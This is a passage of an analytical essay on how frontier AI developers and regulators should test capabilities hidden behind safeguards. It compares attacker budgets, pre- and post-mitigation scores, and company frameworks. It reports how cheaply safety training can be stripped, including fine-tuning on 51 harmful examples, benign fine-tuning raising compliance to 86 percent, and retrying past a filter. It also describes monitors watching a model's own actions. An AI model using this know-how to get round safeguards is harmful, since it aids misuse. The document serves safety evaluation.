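The amount an attacker must spend to get a capability varies widely. According to 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with one of the RAND researchers, estimates put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. Someone who has the weights of such a model avoids that expense. At the low end, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of compute. These are different models, so the figures give only orders of magnitude. But they suggest that an attacker with a budget between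 a few hundred dollars and many millions may get the capability only if they have the weights.

### What to compare the budget with

Harding and Sharadin suggested comparing the compute needed for fine-tuning with the compute used in the original training. This comparison is a reasonable way to judge whether the skill was already in the model, but it doesn't show whether an attacker gains anything by recovering it.

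To count a capability by attacker and budget, the evaluator needs to know what the attacker would do without the model. Let C(a) be the lowest cost at which an actor with access a reaches the threshold using this model, and let C₀ be the lowest cost of reaching it without the model. The model helps the attacker only if C(a) is less than C₀, and the attacker saves the difference. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train and recovering its gated skill costs $50,000. If another model offers the same skill for $5,000, an attacker has no reason to use this one. If the only alternative is to train a new model for $20 million, the gated model saves the attacker $19.95 million. Recovery costs one two-thousandth of the original training cost in both cases, so that ratio doesn't measure how much the model helps the attacker.

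Writers on AI policy call the added danger marginal risk. The safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI jointly published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which treats this risk as minimal if an open model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get. It calls on developers to compare each release with existing tools and models.

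OpenAI made both kinds of comparison before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned them as an adversary might and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that these versions did not reach its high capability thresholds. For the comparison with alternatives, Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Despite the similar scores on this test, OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

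C₀ is hard to measure because it depends on what every other available model can do once someone removes its safeguards. Tse and colleagues say that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines, and Zhang adds that evaluators often struggle to establish a shared baseline.

The baseline also moves, because each release becomes one of the alternatives for the next. Suppose a rule approves any model that adds less than five points to what people can already do. Five releases that add four points each would all pass and together add twenty. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound like this and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. A rule based only on C₀ would approve almost any capability once a competitor had released it. It seems better to keep a fixed threshold for deciding whether a skill is dangerous, and to use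 C₀ separately to judge how much one more model adds.

### Reporting scores from before and after mitigation

S(a, b) has a value for every kind of access and every budget, and no company will measure them all. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) ask for results at two extremes, from a version of the model that refuses nothing and from the version customers use, with its refusal training and filters in place. The first is closer to a helpful-only model than to one with only its gates off, since someone has to undo the refusal training as well.

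Bowen and colleagues, who work at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argue that each result is misleading without the other. The pre-mitigation result estimates the harm an adversary could do with unrestricted access, which matters because attackers can jailbreak a model, misuse a fine-tuning service or steal the weights. The post-mitigation result indicates whether the safeguards stop people who can only send queries. Four combinations are possible:

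| Before mitigation | After mitigation | Implication, according to Bowen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No dangerous capability found | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to offer online or as open weights |
| No dangerous capability found | Often complies | May be safe now, but a stronger model will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous capability | Refuses reliably | May be safe to offer online; no access to the weights, and fine-tuning only behind highly reliable safeguards |
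| Dangerous capability | Often complies | Not safe to deploy in any form until the safeguards improve |

A developer that tested the model only without mitigations couldn't tell the first two cases apart. Refusals make little difference to the safety of a weak model, but they let the developer find out whether its safeguards work before it has to rely on them.

To illustrate the method, Bowen and colleagues tested four models from 2024. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated capability from the multiple-choice chemistry questions in WMDP, which are so mild that the deployed models almost never refused them. To measure compliance, they rewrote questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a classifier judged unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70 to 75 percent of the chemistry questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 55 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro about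 45 percent. GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests, and the other three models complied with 10 to 15 percent.

If 60 percent accuracy is too dangerous, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any deployment, o1 might be safe behind an API, and the other two might be safe even as open weights. If the limit is 80 percent, all four might be safe to deploy, although GPT-4o's weak refusals would still be a reason to worry about its successors. Bowen and colleagues present this as an illustration, which is appropriate given that it uses 39 requests and a stand-in for the real pre-mitigation score.

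Their survey of company practice found only one developer that reported both pre- and post-mitigation results in detail, OpenAI in its report on o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without specifying how often they refused, and published no post-mitigation results. Google reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, although it let customers fine-tune the model on data of their choice. Meta published a single sentence about chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which didn't make clear which version it had tested. Alibaba ran a brief check of refusals for Qwen, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for its V3 model. Outside evaluators such as METR mostly tested post-mitigation models, possibly because companies gave them no other versions.

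That survey is from early 2025, and some practices have changed since then. Still, Anthropic has published ungated cyber scores for Mythos 5.1 but no corresponding scores for Fable 5.1.

One objection is that a developer could stop testing once it had shown either that the model can't do harm or that the safeguards hold, since either is enough to argue for safety. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also help developers and governments plan for stronger models and safeguard failures. They accept a second objection, that building a version without refusals creates something worth stealing, and recommend strict access controls. Where full publication would be dangerous, they would let a company state publicly only whether the model crossed a threshold and give the details to a government body.

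In the invented example, a company that published only the scores of 70 and 28 would show that it has to guard the weights, but readers wouldn't learn that a customer with $10,000 can reach 52, within eight points of the threshold. Bowen and colleagues therefore also ask companies to test how easily attackers can get around the safeguards, for example through jailbreaks and fine-tuning services, and such tests would produce the score of 52.

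### How the gap changes with model size

The same four researchers built *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, software that measures the difference between the two results for open-weight models. This difference, the safety gap, is the rise in effective dangerous capability (accuracy times compliance) once someone removes the safeguards. The figures below use the toolkit's biology results, with safeguards removed by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. Effective capability is calculated from the published accuracy and compliance rates, then rounded.

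| Model | With safeguards | After removal | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
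| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The gap is widest among the larger models in both families, but it doesn't always grow with model size. It shrinks between the 8B and 70B Llama models because the 70B model complied with 18 percent of the dangerous requests even with its safeguards on. For the smallest Qwen model the gap is negative, since that model already complied with most requests and the fine-tuning made it worse.

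The gap also widens for different reasons in the two families. Among the Llama models, the safeguarded score stays near zero at most sizes while the other score doubles. Between the 1.5B and 72B Qwen models, the gap grows by 0.57, more than half of it because the larger model refuses more often. A wider gap can therefore mean a more dangerous model, better refusals or both, which is a reason to publish both scores and not just the difference.

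The "after removal" figures probably underestimate S for someone who holds the weights. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a shorter account of the project, that the toolkit supports only two removal methods and uses small datasets. Fine-tuning, one of the two, also lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models. The other method, which needs no training, left quality almost unchanged and usually produced more compliance.

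An attacker may not have to pay to remove a model's safeguards. When the researchers fine-tuned the 8B Llama model on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, its compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from zero to 86 percent. A company that adapted the model for ordinary business and published the result could accidentally give everyone else a version without the safeguards.

### Guessed budgets, falling costs and tables of verdicts

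Critics can object that nobody knows what an attacker will spend, so the budget is a guess and so is any verdict based on it. Company policies give this objection some support. Zhang surveyed twelve and found that they vary widely. Some use terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and those from Cohere, Nvidia and NAVER don't describe attackers at all. Others are more detailed. For example, the startup Magic specifies a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute.

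Evidence about real attackers can narrow the guess. Zhang draws on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in today's money, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. The $10,000 in the example above matches RAND's upper limit for a single skilled hacker working for a few weeks. But these figures cover whole operations, and a plotter might spend any share of the total on AI.

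The other two views also require this guess. A gated score describes an attacker who spends almost nothing on getting past the gate, and an ungated score depends on how much the evaluators spent on elicitation. Zhang notes that even the number of attempts in a test is an assumption about the attacker, because someone with more time and money can try a hundred times instead of five. Zhang also cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when they had larger computing budgets, which suggests that earlier tests with smaller budgets had underestimated them. Evaluators who don't want to choose a budget can report C(a), the cost at which each actor reaches the threshold, and let readers judge who could afford it.

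Recovering a gated capability also gets cheaper over time, so a correct verdict can become outdated. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance. At that rate, training that costs $80 million today would cost $10 million in two years, even if compute got no cheaper. This trend applies to training, and the cost of getting past a gate can fall much more abruptly. One published jailbreak could cut an anonymous user's cost from thousands of dollars to nothing overnight.

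Every verdict therefore needs a date. A developer can retest a closed model and repair its gate, but it can't recall open weights, so a verdict on open weights has to hold for as long as the files are useful to an attacker. That period may be fairly short, because C₀ falls too, and the old files add little once newer open models offer the same skill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open models only several months behind the closed frontier, while the International AI Safety Report estimates about a year. For an open release, an evaluator could reasonably set the budget by what attackers may be able to do a year or two later.

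The most practical objection, that regulators can enforce one number more easily than a table, has less force for open weights because the table mostly reduces to one number. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like a developer's own. They note that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, giving ordinary users for free whatever the best-funded team willing to publish could recover. They therefore judge open weights by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning.

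For closed models, they would allow assessment of the deployed system as its provider intends it to run. Although they acknowledge that fine-tuning services can override the safeguards of hosted models, this approach may leave out customers who fine-tune the model, and it does leave out anyone who steals the weights. The verdict for these two groups is the most likely to differ from the gated score, so a table with a row for each type of attacker is more useful. The score for someone who holds the weights can determine how well the developer must guard them, the customer's score whether the developer may sell fine-tuning, and the anonymous user's score whether the developer may open the product to the public.

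A developer could still choose attackers and budgets for which its model passes the test. Zhang proposes that evaluators specify the attacker before testing, as medical researchers register their plans before a trial, and that they use shared categories. He compares current evaluations to ratings of companies' environmental and social records. Correlations between the ratings of six major agencies range from only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because each agency chose its own attributes to rate.

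Testing every row properly would also take several attack campaigns, which small evaluators may not be able to afford. A regulator with money for only one test should choose the actor with the most access, because S can't be higher for anyone with less access. If the model stays below the threshold by a suitable margin in that test, it also passes for every other actor at the same budget. The rest of the table has to be tested only if the model fails.

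## What company frameworks and regulations say

Most frontier developers' safety policies combine the three views. A developer tests the model without its safeguards to see whether it has crossed a capability threshold, then judges the deployed system, with safeguards, to decide whether to release it. The policies differ in how firmly they commit the developer to testing without safeguards and in which attackers they consider when judging the deployed system. The exact wording of a few phrases matters a lot, and developers change it often. Anthropic alone published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

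### Anthropic's testing rule

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective May 14, 2025, made the weights view a rule for evaluators. They had to assume that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, so they had to test "models without safety mechanisms" where those mechanisms could hide a dangerous skill. Anthropic's example of such a mechanism was harmlessness training, so the rule covered refusals trained into the weights as well as gates. At a minimum, evaluators had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Under this rule, Zephyr-7B's developer would have had to switch off GUARD-IT before testing, and the score would have been at least 43.10.

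To clear a model, Anthropic needed more than a low score. It also had to explain the result and check that it reflected the model's ability and not a flaw in the test. A run in which a classifier blocked every request would fail that check because, as Harding and Sharadin argue, it contains no attempts to score. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

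The rule also reflected part of the third view, because it required evaluators to consider what a realistic attacker could do. Anthropic limited this to techniques available to a moderately resourced group without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. It left headroom in case someone stole the model in the months after the test or altered it through Anthropic's fine-tuning products. This amounts to estimating S for someone who has the weights and a moderate budget, then adding a margin.

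Gates counted only at the next step, once a model was over the threshold. Anthropic then had to show through red teaming that people with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get consistent, seriously dangerous help from any generally available system. It also needed several layers of defence, quick fixes for jailbreaks and continued monitoring. If it couldn't meet the full standard at once, it could temporarily block responses or switch to a weaker model in one domain, much as Fable 5.1 now routes cyber requests to Opus 4.8.

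Anthropic conceded in a footnote that a model with open weights might never pass this red-teaming test, because fine-tuning removes safeguards easily. The same applied to a closed model that untrusted customers could fine-tune without moderation. A gate therefore counted in a model's favor only where users couldn't change the weights.

### What replaced the rule

Anthropic dropped the rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective April 2, argues that a developer who pauses alone may let those with the weakest protections set the pace. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone.

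The main document under the new policy is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report must describe what Anthropic's models can do and which mitigations are in place, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it.

Neither version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) nor version 3.4, in force since July 8, contains an equivalent of the old testing rule. In the closest passage, Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and gives capability evaluations as an example. It doesn't commit there to testing any particular version of a model, with gates on or off, or to any level of elicitation.

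According to the changelog for Anthropic's policy, its earlier method included specifics such as using 1 percent of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below the threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced these with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers, because it had found that specific methods can become outdated. By 2026 it had dropped the general requirement too.

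Anthropic's thresholds still describe what AI systems have the ability to do, so dropping the rule doesn't mean that it now treats gated capabilities as absent. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers argue that neither the product nor "theft of model weights" will make individuals and small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. A gated score can't support the claim about theft, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the gate. Anthropic also kept running ungated tests after it dropped the rule, as its cyber results for Mythos 5.1 show.

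Version 3.4 changes how an outsider can hold Anthropic to account. If the company had tested only a gated model under version 2.2, a reviewer could have said that it broke its own policy, whereas now the reviewer could say only that the analysis was weak. The argument about stolen weights is part of the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it expects to meet but does not guarantee. Its own plan for this threshold is to maintain or improve its existing protections.

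Outside reviewers could object to a Risk Report that relied on tests run with capabilities gated. Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a model above its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters to the assessment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request a review. The reviewers publish their opinion of the report's reasoning. For a model below the threshold, readers may have only the company's own account.

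In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, welcomes the rewrite's added transparency but notes that the reports still depend largely on self-reporting. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also thinks that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. That is a fair defence of dropping a promise to pause, but it is less convincing for the testing rule, which Anthropic could follow whatever its competitors did.

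The new policy handles gated capabilities better than version 2.2 in one respect. When a Risk Report describes a mitigation, Anthropic must keep to that description or track and report noteworthy departures from it. Readers need to know about these changes because a result measured with a gate in place no longer holds once the gate changes. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to re-approve its safeguards only once a year.

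Version 3.4 also distinguishes more kinds of attacker. Its recommendations for known weapons concern individuals and small teams, while those for novel weapons concern well-resourced groups. Its recommendations for automated research also cover leading states and malicious employees with the highest level of access. Employees may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and some could modify the model without permission. A table of attackers would need a separate row for employees, because they can face weaker gates than customers do even if they steal nothing.

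### OpenAI's change of method

OpenAI began closer to the deployment view. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated December 18, 2023, the company rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after mitigation. It would deploy a model only if the rating after mitigation was medium or lower, and would continue to develop it only if that rating was high or lower. A gate could make a model eligible for release by lowering its rating from high to medium. But a model rated high before mitigation still needed stronger protection against theft.

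If evaluators produce the second rating just by rerunning the capability test with the safeguards on, it covers only the attacks they tried, which is the usual weakness of a gated score.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) moves away from what its changelog calls "the flawed approach" of rerunning capability evaluations on the safeguarded model. The company now measures "the full extent of model capabilities", including gated ones, and assesses each safeguard separately. It adds that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability, which closely describes gating.

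OpenAI designs its capability tests to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. Evaluators use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, which may mean training a separate variant. They adjust their methods to the access they expect attackers to have, and they fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. This method mostly follows the weights view, but it defines "full" capability as what the attacker could extract.

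The condition about refusals can miss steering. An evaluator would notice if a classifier blocked the test questions, but a model under GUARD-IT could meet the condition with its gate still on, because it may answer hazardous questions wrongly without refusing any of them. OpenAI's wider aim rules out testing the model with steering on when the adversary might hold the weights. When the adversary can only send queries, an evaluator could argue that the steered model is the right one to test. That doesn't seem to be what OpenAI intends, because it lists activation steering among its safeguards. Anthropic's old phrase included steering, since it covered any safety mechanism that could obscure a capability.

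The same list includes unlearning and filtered training data. These fit the two-step method less easily than gates do. Evaluators can turn off steering and test again, but a model that never saw certain data has no unfiltered version unless the developer trains one. The model would score lower on the capability test. It is unclear whether OpenAI would then describe the filtering as a safeguard or treat the model as less capable, though the difference might not matter much if the filter worked.

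### Testing scope and safeguard sufficiency at OpenAI

Version 2 applies whenever a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an earlier safeguards report doesn't cover. A large change in access can qualify even if the weights stay the same. OpenAI's examples include opening a model to fine-tuning and releasing its weights, either of which can make existing reports out of date. This is consistent with S(a, b), which can rise when a changes. A model that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

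The results go into two documents. A capabilities report covers what the model can do, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, uses it to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. A safeguards report then lists the ways the harm could occur, the measures against each, the evidence that those measures work and the residual risk. The committee can recommend deployment, ask for more testing or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can accept residual risk.

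A gate can therefore change the decision to deploy but not the capability finding. OpenAI suggests using red teamers' "success per resources" to measure how well safeguards prevent misuse, which is close to counting a capability as present or absent for a given attacker and budget. Other possible evidence includes how often jailbreaks turn up in use and how long the company takes to fix a new one.

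These measures have no pass marks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, says the new version explains more clearly how evaluations and mitigations fit together, but that its safeguards sections generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework commits OpenAI to little. This is its main weakness on gates. Even if two evaluators agreed that a model had reached the High threshold and that red teamers had needed forty hours to get past its gate, they could not use version 2 to settle whether forty hours was enough.

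A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. This bases the baseline cost C₀ on tools that predate most current models, so later releases can't lower it. Anthropic similarly uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its comparison for novel weapons.

Competitors' models can affect the safeguards OpenAI requires of itself, but not its capability findings. If another developer releases a model over one of the thresholds without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements. It must first conclude that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

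### The 2026 additions and the promised revision

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document for legal compliance, and said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document serves as OpenAI's published framework under California law and as a public summary under the European code of practice. It repeats that elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. It sorts cyber and biological capabilities into tiers by what the model could do, then judges residual risk with the safeguards in place. If that risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has added enough protection.

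The risk sections of the new document don't repeat the requirement to test a version that almost never refuses, so the more precise rule remains in the older, voluntary document. They do add a useful duty for OpenAI to record why it considers a risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. For a gated model, the obvious conditions are a reliable jailbreak, stolen weights or a new fine-tuning service.

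For harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, OpenAI suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is the deployment view, and it is reasonable for harms that depend on scale and on how people use the product. A single persuasive text gives little evidence of whether someone could run a campaign.

Under version 2, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, but a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. A gate on the public product is therefore not sufficient for a Critical model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra did meet that threshold, the first of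 its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A filter between Astra and its customers doesn't restrict a copy running inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that, after the preliminary findings about Astra and a separate incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and required stronger isolation for code that models write.

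OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Detectors read the model's activations at each token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that need more computing power. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. The detectors resemble those that guard public products, but these protect against the model's own actions during research, which no test of the customer's version would have covered.

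In the same post, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together across training and deployment. It does not appear to have published the revision by early December 2026. The September announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 framework, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, explains OpenAI's safeguards from training to deployment but does not replace the framework. In version 2, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update.

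### Google DeepMind and four other developers

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its critical capability levels so that gated capabilities count as present. Version 3.1, from April 2026, describes these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". It also distinguishes inherent risk, which a model would pose without mitigations, from residual risk, which remains after mitigations are applied. A gate can therefore lower a model's residual risk but can't keep the model below a critical capability level.

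The definition concerns what would happen if the protection weren't there. It is easy to apply to a filter or a steering vector, but harder to apply when a developer has edited the model's weights. Someone then has to decide whether the edit is a mitigation to disregard or a change to the model itself, which depends on whether it removed any capability.

The frameworks that four other developers published in 2025 cover the whole range between the views. Under Amazon's, from February, evaluators first look for the outer limit of a model's dangerous capabilities and then test whether the safeguards are adequate, which is the order that defenders of the weights view recommend.

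Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, similarly begins with evaluators trying hard to bring out a model's full capabilities, including by fine-tuning it. After Microsoft applies mitigations, it evaluates the model again to make sure that its capabilities now rate as low or medium. This is close to the method that OpenAI abandoned two months later. If the mitigation is a gate, the second rating measures how well the gate performed on the test, but Microsoft reports it as a level of capability.

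Meta's framework from the same month is closest to the third view. Meta asks whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a specified catastrophic scenario. It also asks whether the risk would stay within its limits under the planned form of release, so the same model could pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. Evaluators give the test version the tools and scaffolding that the attacker might use. Because the model must "uniquely" enable the scenario to meet the threshold, the result depends on what other tools can do, and a competitor's release could change it. OpenAI's framework prevents this by fixing the comparison at 2021.

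xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 is the clearest example of the deployment view. It set a condition for deployment that the system should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. The framework also listed tests of the model's underlying knowledge, including WMDP, but the deployment condition depended on the answer rate, so any effective filter could satisfy it without a change to the model.

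A limit of one in twenty is also weaker than it sounds if attackers can try again, and it means little without an assumed number of attempts. If someone rephrases a question twenty times and each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The true figure could be much lower or higher, because attempts on a real filter aren't independent and an operator may ban a user long before the twentieth.

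METR's comparison of twelve company policies uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 2 of OpenAI's. Its account of common practice therefore predates Anthropic's rewrite and includes a testing commitment that Anthropic's main policy no longer contains.

### Public rules and guidance

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific about elicitation than most company policies. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and commits signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the scenario they are studying, as well as the tools and scaffolding of the model's expected use. They can use techniques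 such as fine-tuning, more computing time and better prompts.

The code thus combines two views. Matching the attacker's abilities means testing without the gate wherever an attacker could realistically remove it, and matching the expected use means taking the deployed system into account. The code also provides for outside evaluators to have access to the version of a model with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version where one exists. Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely offered such access.

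Signatories consider gates when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. They define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and add a safety margin. The margin has to allow for insufficient elicitation and for the possibility that someone circumvents or deactivates a mitigation. Safeguards have to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. A developer that releases open weights could hardly claim much credit for GUARD-IT under that condition, because users could delete it.

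METR (2025) has turned these requirements into a template that companies can copy. The version updated on August 13, 2025 has one part on standards for model evaluations, including their rigour, and another on safety mitigations and their effectiveness. METR says the template doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework, but a small developer who starts from it will still keep evidence about the model separate from evidence about the gate.

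California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply mitigations in response. Here too, the capability assessment comes before the safeguards. But the law leaves the method to the developer and doesn't specify whether to test the model with its gates on or off.

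SB 53 works by holding developers to what they publish. According to Anthropic's summary when it endorsed the bill, companies must report on their risk assessments before deploying powerful new models, and they face monetary penalties if they break the commitments in their frameworks. A company that promises to test without safety mechanisms could be penalised for not doing so, while one that promises only to evaluate its models carefully takes on much less legal risk. The law may therefore give lawyers a reason to keep testing clauses vague, although it also makes it harder for companies to drop a precise clause quietly.

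Which document contains a promise matters. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and meets its duties under SB 53 through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which has its own tiers for evaluating capabilities. The fact that Anthropic deleted the testing rule from the voluntary policy therefore doesn't settle what it must do under California law. OpenAI similarly keeps its rule about refusals in the Preparedness Framework and its legal commitments in the newer document.

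In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of its guidance on managing misuse risk in January 2025. The draft has separate objectives for managing the risk of model theft, measuring the risk of misuse, and making sure the developer has managed that risk before deployment. This structure fits the third view best, since a thief and a user present different problems. The guidance is voluntary, so a developer could adopt the structure and still choose a weak test.

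### How the texts compare

The table covers the texts with the clearest positions. Where a developer has no specific rule for open weights, the last column shows what its general rule implies for them.

| Text | Model tested | Treatment of gates | Treatment of open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | A version without safety mechanisms that could hide the skill | No effect on the threshold; credited in the safeguards assessment | Safeguards may be unable to pass red teaming |
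| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Not specified | Credited in the estimate of remaining risk | The recommended arguments must cover stolen weights, where gates don't help |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A version that almost never refuses, with the best settings and scaffolds | No effect on the threshold; assessed one by one in a safeguards report | Evaluators fine-tune the model before testing |
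| OpenAI, governance framework (May 2026) | Not specified in the risk sections | Credited in the estimate of residual risk | Mitigations take account of how the company releases the model |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | The model as it would be without mitigations | No effect on critical levels; lower residual risk | A gate that users can delete lowers residual risk very little |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | The model with strong elicitation, then again after mitigation | Can lower the capability rating | A rating that depends on a gate wouldn't hold after release |
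| Meta (February 2025) | A version with the tools an attacker might use | Depends on the planned release | Assessed as a form of release in its own right |
| xAI (August 2025) | The deployed system, with separate tests of knowledge | Can satisfy the condition for deployment | An answer rate measured behind a filter wouldn't hold after release |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | A model elicited at least as well as the relevant attackers could manage | Credited, with a margin for circumvention | Safeguards must suit the form of release |
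| SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Left to the developer | Left to the developer, who must explain its mitigations | Left to the developer |

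## Whether suppression hides a capability or removes it

Zephyr-7B scored almost the same on the hazardous cyber questions after RMU, a weight edit, as it did behind the GUARD-IT gate. The gate hides the skill, since switching the gate off brings the skill back. The score after RMU is harder to interpret, because the edit may have erased the skill or only made it harder to reach.

Evaluators can measure what the model outputs, what a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) can still detect, and how much further training it takes to restore the capability. These three measures often give different results for the same model.

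### Identical outputs, different contents

A score near chance shows that a model failed on certain questions in a certain format. Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 in the test. The researchers then had a weaker model propose candidate answers and asked the refusing models a yes-or-no question about each one. When the correct answer was on the list, the refusing models picked it 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 96.2 percent for the original model. The list may explain part of this accuracy, since across all 159 facts the refusing models did slightly worse than the weaker model's own majority answer.

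With RMU, results differed more clearly between test formats. RMU retrains a model to move its activations on the target material towards a random direction. In the deepest of Proud and Fram's RMU edits, accuracy at ranking possible completions fell to between 47 and 60 percent, yet yes-or-no questions still brought out every true answer in all eight runs. Those edits also damaged other abilities more than the researchers' limits allowed.

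Multiple-choice tests can also make a model that has learned no virology look as if it has. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology part of WMDP, where random guessing scores 25. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second version of the test they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them.

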